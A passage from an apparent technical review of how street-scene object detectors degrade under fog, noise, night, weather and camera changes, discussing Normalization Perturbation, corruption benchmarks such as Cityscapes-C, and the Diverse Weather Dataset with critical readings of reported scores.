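The baseline lost about 36 points in both unfamiliar domains. Unfreezing the first two stages raised its score on Cityscapes by 1.4 points but lowered its scores by 5.7 points in fog and 1.3 on BDD100K. This is called "domain style overfitting" because the extra freedom to fit the source images improved detection in the source domain but worsened it in the others.

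Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023) offer some independent support in *Mind the Backbone*. They warn that further training a pre-trained backbone can distort features that would have been useful in other domains. They measured a backbone's vulnerability to this distortion by the size of its training updates relative to its weights, and found that backbones with higher values did worse outside the source domain.

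Fan and colleagues then measured where in the network the domains differ. For each image they took the channel statistics at each stage, which gives one long list of means and standard deviations per image. To compare the lists from two datasets, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its usual squared form, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

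where *x* and *x*′ come from one dataset, *y* and *y*′ from the other, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. The function *k* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. Take a single channel mean and let *k* be e to the power −(difference)²/2. If two source images have values of 0 and 1, and two target images 3 and 4, the average similarity is 0.80 within each dataset and 0.04 between them, so the squared MMD is about 1.5. If the target values are 1 and 2, it drops to about 0.4. It is zero when the two datasets have the same distribution.

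The gap was larger in the shallow stages, and part of it carried through to the deep ones. The detector with no frozen stages had a larger gap than the baseline at every stage. Fan and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers pick up the style and that the deep layers cannot correct for it.

Part of the reason they can't is probably batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel at many points in ResNet-50. In these detectors it is frozen too, so it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, whatever the statistics of the current image. The channel from the first section has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 by day. If the stored mean and standard deviation are 5 and 2.24, these become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A typical next step turns negative values into zero, which leaves 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. At dusk the same channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the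 same rescaling they run from −1.79 to −0.45, so all four become zero, and the pattern of edges in the image is lost before it reaches the deep layers. A real ResNet has many other channels, learned offsets and connections that skip layers, so the loss is rarely this complete.

MMD is less reliable for comparing stages than for comparing two detectors at the same stage, because the number of channels and the range of their values differ between stages. A large MMD also doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. In experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, MMD alone had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with target error. Combining MMD with source error gave a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for source error alone, but only when they fitted the combination separately for each test condition, which requires knowing target errors under that condition.

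### Normalization Perturbation

If the later layers fail because they have only ever received daytime channel statistics, one remedy is to vary those statistics during training. Adaptive instance normalisation swaps a photograph's channel mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for those of a style image. Normalization Perturbation (NP) does without the style image. It multiplies the photograph's own statistics by random numbers *α* and *β*, so the new standard deviation is *ασ* and the new mean is *βμ*. Each value *x* then becomes

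$$y = \alpha\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\mu = \alpha(x-\mu) + \beta\mu = \alpha x + (\beta-\alpha)\mu$$

The standard deviation cancels, so the method needs only the mean of each channel. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 1.4 for the channel with values 2, 4, 6 and 8, whose mean is 5. Each value becomes 0.5*x* + 4.5, which gives 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. The mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation halves, but the order of strong and weak responses stays the same.

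Fan and colleagues draw *α* and *β* separately for every channel of every image, from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.75. They apply the change after stages 1 and 2, with a probability of 0.5, and only during training, so the finished detector runs exactly like the baseline. As written, the formula gives a negative *α* in about 9% of draws, which inverts the channel's pattern. This seems to matter little, since the detector scored 42.0 in fog and 28.9 on BDD100K with numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 2, which are never negative.

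With the standard settings, NP scored 58.7 on Cityscapes, 44.0 in fog and 30.1 on BDD100K. It doubled the score in fog without lowering the score on Cityscapes, the source domain. Repainting the training images, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for ImageNet, also helped in unfamiliar domains but lowered the Cityscapes score by 6.2 points. Fan and colleagues attribute this drop to damaged image content.

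Taking the channel statistics from extra style images, instead of drawing random factors, gave 42.0 in fog and 29.0 on BDD100K, so most of the benefit comes from varying the statistics at all. MixStyle, an earlier method that mixes the statistics of different training images, reached only 30.1 and 26.5, perhaps because the Cityscapes images look too much alike for mixing to add much variety.

The random change also has to apply to whole channels. The detector scored 25.3 in fog when Fan and colleagues perturbed each feature value independently, and 24.9 when they varied the perturbation by position in the image, neither far above the baseline's 22.0.

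The choice of stage mattered about as much:

| NP applied after | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stages 1 and 2 | Stages 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 59.3 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 40.7 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| BDD100K | 29.6 | 29.5 | 24.2 | 30.1 | 29.9 |

Fan and colleagues read this as evidence that the shallow layers are the source of the problem, and they credit their results to improved shallow layers. But stages 1 and 2 are frozen in all of these detectors, so without the perturbation an image produces the same features there in the baseline and the NP detector. The baseline still scores 22.0 in fog and the NP detector 44.0, so the improvement must come from the later layers, which have learned to work with a wider range of channel statistics. This also explains the weak result at stage 3. A perturbation applied after that stage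 does not vary stage 3's input, so stage 3 still trains on only daytime statistics. The change of style enters at the shallow layers, but most of the damage seems to come from later layers that training has fitted to a narrow range of statistics.

The extended version, NP+, perturbs some channels more than others. It computes the variance of each channel's mean across a batch of training images and divides it by the largest such variance, which gives each channel a factor *δ* between 0 and 1. The formula becomes

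$$y = \alpha x + \delta(\beta-\alpha)\mu$$

If three channels have variances of 4, 1 and 0.2, their factors are 1, 0.25 and 0.05. NP+ multiplies the first channel's mean by *β*, as NP does. It multiplies the third channel's mean by roughly *α*, the same factor as its standard deviation, so it does little more than rescale that channel. NP+ is based on the idea that only some channels carry style. In a separate style-transfer test, Fan and colleagues transferred a style using only the 20% of channels that differed most between the two images, while the other 80% transferred almost none of it.

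On plain Cityscapes images, NP+ did slightly worse than NP, scoring 43.2 in fog and 29.9 on BDD100K, because the images differ too little in style to show which channels are sensitive. Colour augmentation adds variety, and with it NP+ scored 46.3 in fog and 32.8 on BDD100K. NP with the same augmentation scored 45.2 and 32.6, so choosing the channels added 1.1 and 0.2 points.

### How much of the gap is style

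Foggy Cityscapes is the clearest test of how much of the loss comes from missing information, because its scenes and boxes are the same as in Cityscapes. The baseline lost 36.1 points there, all because of the fog. NP recovered 22.0 of those points on the same test images, so missing information did not cause at least about 61% of the loss. NP+ and colour augmentation together raise that share to 67%. The remaining 12 points could come from style that the method doesn't cover or from distant cars hidden by the fog, and these scores don't show how much each contributes.

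NP also gives a strong result for a detector trained without foggy images. Fan and colleagues list nine domain adaptation methods that added unlabelled foggy images to their training data, and the best of them reached 43.3.

However, computed fog suits NP unusually well. For objects at one distance, fog multiplies each pixel by a constant and adds another constant, and NP does the same to each channel. Light fog with a brightness of 0.9 that lets through 37% of the light from a scene with an average brightness of 0.5 corresponds to an *α* of 0.37 and a *β* of 1.5. Both are within one standard deviation of 1, so NP often draws similar values during training. The match is only approximate, because NP acts on features instead of pixels and the effect of real fog varies with distance. Even so, a large gain on Foggy Cityscapes shows less about snow, glare or a different camera than a gain on real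 fog in new scenes would.

The gain was much smaller on BDD100K, which has both real weather and new scenes. NP recovered 8.3 of the 36.3 points, or 23%, and NP+ with augmentation recovered 30%. The remaining gap is not necessarily lost information, because BDD100K differs from Cityscapes in its cities, cameras and mix of objects, and may be a harder test. Even a detector trained on BDD100K might score below 58.1 there, in which case domain shift would explain only part of the 36.3-point gap.

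The gain on BDD100K did not require perturbing features, since plain colour augmentation scored 30.5, slightly more than NP. Colour augmentation alone gained 8.7 points and NP alone gained 8.3, but together they gained only 10.8, which suggests that they mostly fix the same failures. Fan and colleagues reasonably remark that augmentation depends on how well it matches the target dataset, but the same applies to NP and fog.

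It is not unusual in this field for a simple method to do so well. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised training methods for image classifiers with ordinary training. When they tuned everything with equal care, ordinary training matched or beat all eight, with an average accuracy of 67.0% over seven collections of images. They also argue that how researchers choose a method's settings greatly affects the result and should count as part of the method. Fan and colleagues chose the strength and probability of the perturbation using scores on the target domains, which an engineer preparing for unknown weather would not have. This probably gave them only a small advantage, since the detector still scored between 40.1 and 44.3 in fog with the other noise distributions they tried.

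The unfreezing test also supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. Unfreezing the first two stages widened the gap by 5.7 points in fog, from 36.1, and by 1.3 points on BDD100K, from 36.3. The BDD100K increase is small enough that repeated training runs might not reproduce it. Most of the gap was already present when these stages were frozen and had not been trained on Cityscapes. They had been trained on ImageNet, which has its own style, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, but the experiments don't show how much that style contributed to the gap.

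Sensor noise remains almost untested in these experiments. *Towards Robust Object Detection Invariant to Real-World Domain Shifts* repeats the claim that noise is one cause of style differences, but Foggy Cityscapes adds no grain to its daytime photographs, and in BDD100K any effect of noise is mixed up with the effects of new streets, weather and cameras. The variant that most resembles noise, perturbing every feature value independently, gained 4.6 points on BDD100K and 3.3 in fog, while perturbing whole channels gained 8.3 and 22.0. Some of the BDD100K images may have been grainy enough for independent perturbation to help, but a score averaged over the whole collection can't confirm this.

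## Laboratory tests with added noise, blur and weather

Researchers isolate the effect of noise by adding it digitally to photographs that already have hand-drawn boxes and running the same detector on both versions. The people and cars do not move, so any fall in the score comes from the noise. The same method works for blur, weather and compression.

### The 2019 benchmarks

Michaelis and colleagues built three benchmarks this way: Pascal-C and COCO-C from everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C from street scenes. Their 15 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, an earlier test for image classifiers, and fall into four groups:

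- Noise: Gaussian noise adds a random value from a bell curve to every pixel, shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, fog, raised brightness, and frost, which consists of pictures of ice laid over the photograph.
- Digital: altered contrast, coarse pixels, JPEG compression and an elastic distortion that bends the image locally.

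Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages 75 scores, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities, and the three kinds of noise account for a fifth of them. Michaelis and colleagues ask engineers not to train on any of the 15, because they want to measure how well a detector handles degradation that was absent from its training. They supply four other corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

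Detectors tested in 2019 kept roughly 30% to 60% of their clean scores when images were corrupted. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on PASCAL VOC, from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes. The smaller relative drop on PASCAL VOC may be partly due to its looser overlap threshold, but scoring doesn't explain the difference between COCO and Cityscapes, which use the same strict average. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

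Small objects are harder to recover from noise. Suppose a woman's coat and the wall behind her differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to the image. A single pixel is then a poor guide to whether it shows coat or wall. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to 0.075, a quarter of the difference. If she is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, 10 by 25 blocks remain, which is enough to show her outline. If she is far away and only 4 pixels wide and 10 tall, two or three blocks remain, too few to tell her from a post.

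Michaelis and colleagues also swapped parts of the detector. On COCO, four increasingly strong backbones raised Faster R-CNN's clean score from 36.3 to 41.3, but the corruptions lowered the score by about 18 points with each one. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate final stage, scored 4.1 points higher than Faster R-CNN on clean images with the same ResNet-50 backbone, but only 1.9 points higher on corrupted ones. They conclude that a better final stage can't extract more from an image that the backbone has already encoded badly.

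### Old and current detectors on Cityscapes-C

*GIFT* (2026) reports scores for every corruption. The table below compares three of its detectors. One is the standard Faster R-CNN. Another trains only its detection stages and leaves DINOv2 unchanged. DINOv2 is a vision foundation model, a large image network pre-trained on a very broad collection of images and reused for other tasks. GIFT itself, the best detector listed, also adjusts DINOv2 slightly while preserving much of its pre-trained structure. The percentages show how much of its clean score each detector kept.

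| Corruption | Standard Faster R-CNN | Unchanged DINOv2 | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 42.2 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| Brightness | 32.0 (76%) | 42.5 (97%) | 61.4 (98%) |
| Elastic distortion | 40.1 (95%) | 42.1 (96%) | 61.0 (97%) |
| Fog | 29.8 (71%) | 39.5 (90%) | 58.2 (93%) |
| Contrast | 24.1 (57%) | 38.9 (88%) | 58.0 (93%) |
| Coarse pixels | 18.7 (44%) | 35.9 (82%) | 53.3 (85%) |
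| Defocus blur | 17.2 (41%) | 33.9 (77%) | 49.8 (79%) |
| JPEG compression | 15.1 (36%) | 31.8 (72%) | 48.1 (77%) |
| Motion blur | 18.3 (43%) | 33.1 (75%) | 48.0 (77%) |
| Frost | 12.3 (29%) | 31.5 (72%) | 44.2 (70%) |
| Glass blur | 16.5 (39%) | 27.3 (62%) | 43.2 (69%) |
| Snow | 2.2 (5%) | 25.2 (57%) | 39.8 (63%) |
| Shot noise | 1.1 (3%) | 16.3 (37%) | 25.1 (40%) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 (1%) | 14.5 (33%) | 23.2 (37%) |
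| Impulse noise | 1.1 (3%) | 13.5 (31%) | 20.6 (33%) |
| Zoom blur | 2.1 (5%) | 13.7 (31%) | 19.2 (31%) |
| Average (mPC) | 15.4 (36%) | 29.3 (67%) | 43.5 (69%) |

*GIFT* labels all these scores mAP50, but the standard detector's figures may come from the stricter average over overlap thresholds. On clean Cityscapes images, Fan and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scored 58.1 mAP50, while Michaelis and colleagues' scored 36.4 on the stricter measure. The standard detector's 42.2 is closer to the stricter figure. Small differences between the standard detector and the other two therefore mean little. A stricter measure can also make the percentages fall faster.

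The comparison between the two DINOv2 detectors is more reliable. GIFT scores 18.7 points higher than the other on clean images, but both keep nearly the same share of their score under corruption, 69% for GIFT and 67% for the other. GIFT's adjustments mostly improved detection in general, and the pre-trained network seems to have supplied most of the robustness.

### Does the pattern fit style and lost information?

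This explanation seems at first to fit the results well. GIFT keeps 93% to 98% of its score under changes in brightness, contrast and fog, which roughly shift and rescale the pixel values and so leave the information in place. It keeps only 33% to 40% under noise, because rescaling can't undo it.

The amount of change in the pixels doesn't explain the difference. Michaelis and colleagues measured it for each corruption on PASCAL VOC and found that fog and brightness alter the whole image heavily but leave its local structure intact, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels but does drastic damage to detection. Faster R-CNN even did slightly better on corruptions that changed the pixels more, though with only 15 corruptions, the correlation of 0.45 could be chance.

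But lost information can't explain why the standard detector scores 0.5 under Gaussian noise. GIFT's scores at each severity show this:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.6 | 40.0 | 21.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Shot noise | 51.2 | 42.8 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Impulse noise | 45.5 | 33.1 | 20.4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 58.9 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 41.4 | 36.9 |
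| Snow | 51.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| Fog | 60.4 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 57.5 | 55.0 |

The standard detector averaged 0.5 over the five levels of Gaussian noise, so its score at level 1 must have been at most about 2.7. GIFT scored 48.6 at that level, 78% of its clean score. A different overlap threshold is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most of the objects were still recognisable in the mildly noisy images, and the standard detector missed nearly all of them because of what it had learned from clean images. In that sense it overfitted to the source domain, although noise changes more than an image's style.

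At level 5, GIFT finds almost nothing. These scores don't show whether the information is gone or the detector needs training on noisy images to use what remains.

Zoom blur doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. It imitates a camera that zooms while the shutter is open, by averaging progressively enlarged copies of the image. In a copy enlarged by 5%, an object 600 pixels from the centre moves 30 pixels outward, but its labelled box stays where it was. Some of the drop in score may come from predicted boxes that fit the smeared object reasonably well but no longer overlap enough with the labelled box.

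Noise also isn't the worst corruption in every task. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), the accuracy of an image classifier built on DINOv2 fell from 84.5% on clean images to 73.5% under shot noise and 67.2% under either motion blur or snow. For GIFT, shot noise is much worse than either. The two tests may differ in severity, but noise mainly hiding small objects would explain the reversal, since a classifier usually gets a photograph of one large object, while a street scene contains many distant cars and people.

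### Unmatched severities

GIFT loses 14.1 points under the mildest Gaussian noise and 7.7 in the densest fog. The gap between keeping 93% in fog and 37% under noise therefore partly reflects how strong the benchmark's designers made each corruption. Level 3 fog is not physically equivalent to level 3 noise. The levels also don't rank snow by difficulty, since both GIFT and Cauvis, the detector with the second-highest mPC in the *GIFT* paper's comparison, do worse at level 2 than at level 3.

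Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, regard level 1 as too weak and level 5 as too strong, and use only level 3. At level 3, GIFT keeps 93% of its score in fog and 35% under Gaussian noise, so the difference between fog and noise doesn't depend on using the extreme levels. Tying each level to a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres or electrons per pixel, would be more informative.

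Foggy Cityscapes adds fog that thickens with distance. Michaelis and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 on clean images, 30.2 at a visibility of about 600 metres, 25.1 at 300 metres and 18.7 at 150 metres. It therefore kept 51% of its score in the thickest fog, whereas the standard detector in the *GIFT* table kept 71% averaged over all five levels of the benchmark's fog. The benchmark's fog doesn't thicken with distance, because the photographs in PASCAL VOC and COCO come without distance data. It therefore probably leaves visible some distant cars that real fog would hide first.

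The average over corruptions is just as arbitrary. GIFT averages 23 on the three kinds of noise and 55 on the four digital corruptions, so a benchmark with more noise corruptions would give it a much lower mPC. Elastic distortion, which a car's camera will hardly ever produce, counts as much as fog.

The rule against training on the corruptions has also become hard to enforce. Foundation models train on vast numbers of real photographs, some of which are bound to be noisy or blurred. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* found that a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 70% of its accuracy under shot noise, while one trained on computer-generated images kept 12%. The paper attributes the gap to corruptions that are already present in real photographs but not in the generated images. DINOv2's robustness may therefore come partly from similar images in its training data.

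### How realistic the added noise is

The benchmark adds noise to a finished photograph, after the image signal processor has run. The added noise is easier to handle than real camera noise in one way, because it is independent from pixel to pixel and averages out quickly. It is harder in another, because it hasn't been denoised and, at the upper levels, it covers a sunlit street with grain that a working camera would produce only in very dim light.

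The tests also apply each corruption separately. A rainy night combines noise, motion blur, low contrast and glare, and a detector that works under each of them alone might not work under all four together.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether performance under added corruptions predicts performance in real bad weather. They tested networks trained on Cityscapes for semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) on the 15 corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The networks' average score under corruption had a correlation of 0.76 with their score on ACDC. They conclude that added corruptions are a reliable proxy overall.

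That conclusion seems too strong. A correlation of 0.76 means that networks which do well on one set tend to do well on the other, and much of that would arise because some networks are better overall. It doesn't mean that scores fall by the same amount on both sets. Results also varied by condition. Added snow had a correlation of 0.87 with real snow, but added fog had only 0.35 with real fog. Oddly, added frost predicted real fog better, with 0.68. The brightness corruption makes a daytime photograph lighter, so its low correlation with real night images, 0.27, is unsurprising. None of these comparisons isolates sensor noise, so they don't test whether the added noise is realistic.

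### Changing the camera instead of the picture

Baek and colleagues used a real camera to degrade images. They photographed pictures on a screen to build ImageNet-ES, a benchmark for classifiers. Its test images cover 27 manually set combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, each with the room lights on and off.

A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly and, on average, 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings. With the lights on, it reached 79.0% for the best settings and 4.5% for the worst. Switching the lights off lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points when the camera chose its own exposure. The settings mattered far more than the room light, but the test photographed a glowing screen, whose visibility depends less on room light than a pedestrian's does on street lamps. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that real objects would make the test more realistic.

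ResNet-50 scored 32.2% with the camera's automatic exposure, below the average for the manual settings. Baek and colleagues say that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, whereas some of the settings that worked best for the classifier made pictures so pale that people would struggle to recognise the object.

Training ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that heavily alter training images by computer, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the large gain on artificial corruptions didn't carry over to images from a real camera. In a separate comparison, replacing half the training images with real photographs from the test room raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%, and on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 51.8%.

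ImageNet-ES doesn't isolate noise, because a higher ISO also brightens the picture. A poor score at ISO 16,000 could come from noise or from a picture that is mostly white.

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They ran common detectors on the video because they had no access to Tesla's own. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 in some frames for three detectors, including Faster R-CNN.

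They then filmed another car in the dark from five metres away, using a phone, and ran Faster R-CNN on the videos. The detector's confidence became steadier when they raised the ISO from 300 to 3,200, but less steady when they slowed the shutter from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. Noise was probably not the main problem in this scene, since the car filled 42% of the frame and a detector could average over many pixels.

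A higher ISO and a slower shutter both brighten the image, so brightness alone can't explain why they had opposite effects. The phone may have compensated automatically, with a faster shutter at high ISO and a lower ISO at slow shutter speeds. Both results would then show the benefit of a short exposure. A test with one phone and one detector isn't enough to recommend a high ISO for cars, but it does show that a noisier setting isn't always worse.

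### Corruption tests for 3D detectors

A car also needs to know how far away an object is, so 3D detectors output boxes with a position in metres, a size and a heading, from cameras alone or with the help of lidar. As *RoboFusion* (2024) describes, Dong and co-authors created KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for such detectors in 2023 by adding 27 kinds of camera and lidar corruption to two sets of driving recordings. They corrupted only the validation images, so the detectors still train on clean ones. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also lists a Waymo-C.

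The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes. It can therefore reveal when a detector fits a box perfectly around a blurred pedestrian in the image but places her ten metres too far away, which Cityscapes-C can't.

The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) tests camera-based detectors on KITTI-C with 12 corruptions and on a version of nuScenes-C with six corruptions at three severities. Its nuScenes-C scores aren't comparable with those from the version with 27 corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses all 27, but its KITTI-C score covers only cars at moderate difficulty, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

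### Cause and frequency

In all the tests with added corruption, each degraded image has a clean counterpart with the same objects in the same places, so a different mix of objects can't explain the standard detector's drop from 42.2 to 0.5 under Gaussian noise. Running a second detector on the same images can show that some of the objects were still recognisable.

The tests don't measure how often a car encounters such images. mPC weights all 75 conditions equally, but a car might drive through fog on twenty days a year and never encounter impulse noise. How much GIFT's score of zero under the strongest noise matters depends on what share of night images are that noisy. Estimating that share requires images from real nights, which also bring in the differences in streets and traffic that the laboratory tests remove.

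## Tests on road images from other weather, hours, places and cameras

Road images taken at other times of day and in other cities are closer to the conditions a car will meet than images with added noise. However, most benchmarks measure only the combined effect of style, lost information and harder scenes.

### The Diverse Weather Dataset

*Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation* (Wu and Deng, 2022) introduced the Diverse Weather Dataset to test detectors trained on a single condition. The dataset has 19,395 training images and 8,313 test images from clear daytime scenes, plus four test sets from other conditions. Its bounding boxes cover seven classes: cars, trucks, buses, people, riders, bicycles and motorcycles.

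The table below gives mAP50 scores for two detectors trained only on the clear daytime images. The Faster R-CNN scores come from *CD-FKD* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The scores for RF-DETR-L, a recent transformer detector fast enough for real-time use, come from *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). *RT-SDGOD* also reports the share of labelled objects that RF-DETR-L missed.

| Test condition | Images | Faster R-CNN | RF-DETR-L | Objects RF-DETR-L missed |
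|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,313 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 8.6% |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 11.9% |
| Daytime fog | 3,775 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 28.6% |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | 27.9 | 52.6 | 16.9% |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | 12.1 | 33.5 | 26.7% |

Faster R-CNN kept two thirds of its clear-day score on clear nights but only 22% on rainy nights. RF-DETR-L kept 82% on clear nights and 49% on rainy nights. Which weather is harder depends on the detector, since Faster R-CNN scored higher in fog than at rainy dusk and RF-DETR-L did the reverse.

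Papers often average a detector's scores across the four unfamiliar conditions, and *GIFT* reports an average 2.9 points higher than the previous best detector's. Each condition has equal weight in the average, so one rainy-night image counts about ten times as much as one clear-night image.

Baseline scores also vary between papers. Wu and Deng's *Single DGOD* (2022) reports that its method beat the baselines by 3% on clear nights, but the method's score of 36.6 is the same as that of the ordinary Faster R-CNN in Lee and colleagues' table. One possible reason is the feature pyramid network (FPN), which lets a detector search grids of several resolutions and helps it find small objects. Lee and colleagues use an FPN. Wu and Deng's published code also includes one, but the detector in their paper did not. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one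 method is better than another.

Both Zhang, Gao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report scores for rain and fog without saying whether the images are photographs of real weather or clear photographs with computer-generated rain or fog. Rendered weather, such as the fog in Foggy Cityscapes, probably lacks the extra photon noise of real weather, and rendered rain may leave out the drops on the windscreen. A low score on rendered images is therefore good evidence that a detector depends on the look of its training images, but weak evidence of how well it would work in heavy rain. There is less doubt about the clear-night images, since real night photographs are easy to collect.

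Comparing detectors on the same test images avoids some of these problems. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained nine real-time detectors of similar size on the clear daytime images. Seven of them scored between 61.1 and 64.1 on clear days, but between 16.9 and 32.9 on rainy nights. RT-DETRv3 fell from 62.8 to 16.9, while DEIMv2 fell from 63.9 to 32.9. Both detectors ran on the same images, so lost information and a different mix of objects can't explain the 16-point gap between them on rainy nights. About a third of RT-DETRv3's loss of 45.9 points must come from the detector itself, and the share could be larger. An engineer could learn almost nothing about how these seven detectors perform on rainy nights from their clear-day scores.

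### Which objects suffer most

These detectors fail under changed conditions mainly by missing objects. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues gradually degraded clear daytime images, transformer detectors missed more and more objects, but they rarely confused one class with another and produced slightly fewer false detections.

On the benchmark, mAP50 can differ widely between conditions even when the miss rates are similar. RF-DETR-L's miss rate was only 3.3 percentage points higher on clear nights than on clear days, but its mAP50 was 12.2 points lower. Its miss rate was slightly higher in fog than on rainy nights, yet its mAP50 was 14.7 points higher in fog. Cars probably dominate the miss rate because they are so common, whereas mAP gives rare classes the same weight as cars. Confident false detections also lower mAP without raising the miss rate.

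The next table breaks the scores down by class. The Faster R-CNN scores come from *Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization*.

| Class | Faster R-CNN, fog | RF-DETR-L, fog | RF-DETR-L, rainy dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 49.7 | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| Truck | 21.5 | 40.0 | 64.6 |
| Bus | 28.1 | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| Person | 33.2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Rider | 35.5 | 49.2 | 32.3 |
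| Bicycle | 29.7 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Motorcycle | 26.3 | 44.7 | 33.5 |

Cars have the highest score in every column. Trucks have the lowest Faster R-CNN score in fog, which is odd if fog alone is responsible, since trucks are large and should stay visible for longer than bicycles. RF-DETR-L scored 24.6 points higher on trucks at rainy dusk than in fog, but 16.9 points lower on riders. A difference in visibility alone would move both scores in the same direction. More likely, the fog and dusk images show different streets, with different kinds of trucks and riders, or were labelled differently. Without clear-day scores for each class, one also can't tell whether fog makes trucks hard to detect or whether they already were.

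Scores for rare classes are also unstable. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained DEIMv2 with Normalization Perturbation (NP), Fan and colleagues' method of randomly changing channel statistics, its mAP50 at rainy dusk rose from 51.0 to 54.5. About three quarters of that gain came from motorcycles, whose score rose from 47.5 to 65.7. The score for people rose by one point.

Detectors may miss some objects partly because the image has lost information and partly because they use what remains poorly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues took a confident detection, found the small part of the image that the detector responded to most strongly, and covered or blurred it. Confidence dropped sharply, but covering or blurring a random region of similar size made almost no difference. A patch of glare in the wrong place could therefore make such a detector miss a person whose outline is still mostly visible.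 The glare destroys some information, but a detector that used more of the person's body wouldn't need the hidden part.

### From day to night and from one camera to another

In *Robust Object Detection via Instance-Level Temporal Cycle Confusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the BDD100K driving videos into day and night, trained Faster R-CNN on one part and tested it on the other. They also trained a detector on recordings from the front-left or front-right camera of Waymo's cars, which have cameras facing in five directions, and tested it on BDD100K's night videos.

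Fan and colleagues repeated these tests with NP and NP+, the version that perturbs some channels more than others and adds random colour changes and blur. The scores are mAP50.

| Training and test images | Faster R-CNN | With NP | With NP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K day, tested on BDD100K night | 31.4 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| BDD100K night, tested on BDD100K day | 33.0 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Waymo front left, tested on BDD100K night | 19.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
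| Waymo front right, tested on BDD100K night | 17.3 | 29.4 | 38.7 |

The tests within BDD100K cover eight classes and the Waymo tests cover only three, so scores are comparable only within a row. The table also doesn't show how much accuracy a detector loses at night. Measuring this loss would require the score of a detector trained and tested at night, which would indicate how hard the night images are in themselves.

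NP+ added 5.4 points when a detector trained on daytime images was tested at night, but 22.5 when one trained on Waymo's front-left camera was tested on BDD100K. If darkness mainly shifted the channel statistics, the gain at night would probably be larger. Two explanations fit these scores. Noise and glare may cause much of the loss at night, or BDD100K's daytime videos, which include varied weather, may already train a detector to tolerate several styles, leaving less for NP+ to correct.

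Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between Waymo and BDD100K to the changed camera angle, although they also mention the different sensors. Their additional tests suggest that the angle matters much less than the other changes. A detector trained on Waymo's front camera scored 57.7 on Waymo's front-left camera and 54.0 on its side-left camera, where the angle changed but the collection of recordings did not. A detector trained on Waymo's front-left camera scored only 19.6 on BDD100K. The comparison is imperfect because the first detector was moved from front to side views and the second from side to front, and because the BDD100K night images may be harder for any detector.

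Moving to BDD100K also changes the camera, its image signal processor, the streets, the lighting and the labels. NP+ gained 22.5 points on the same test images, which lost information can't explain. This large gain suggests that style accounts for a good part of the gap.

### Causes other than style

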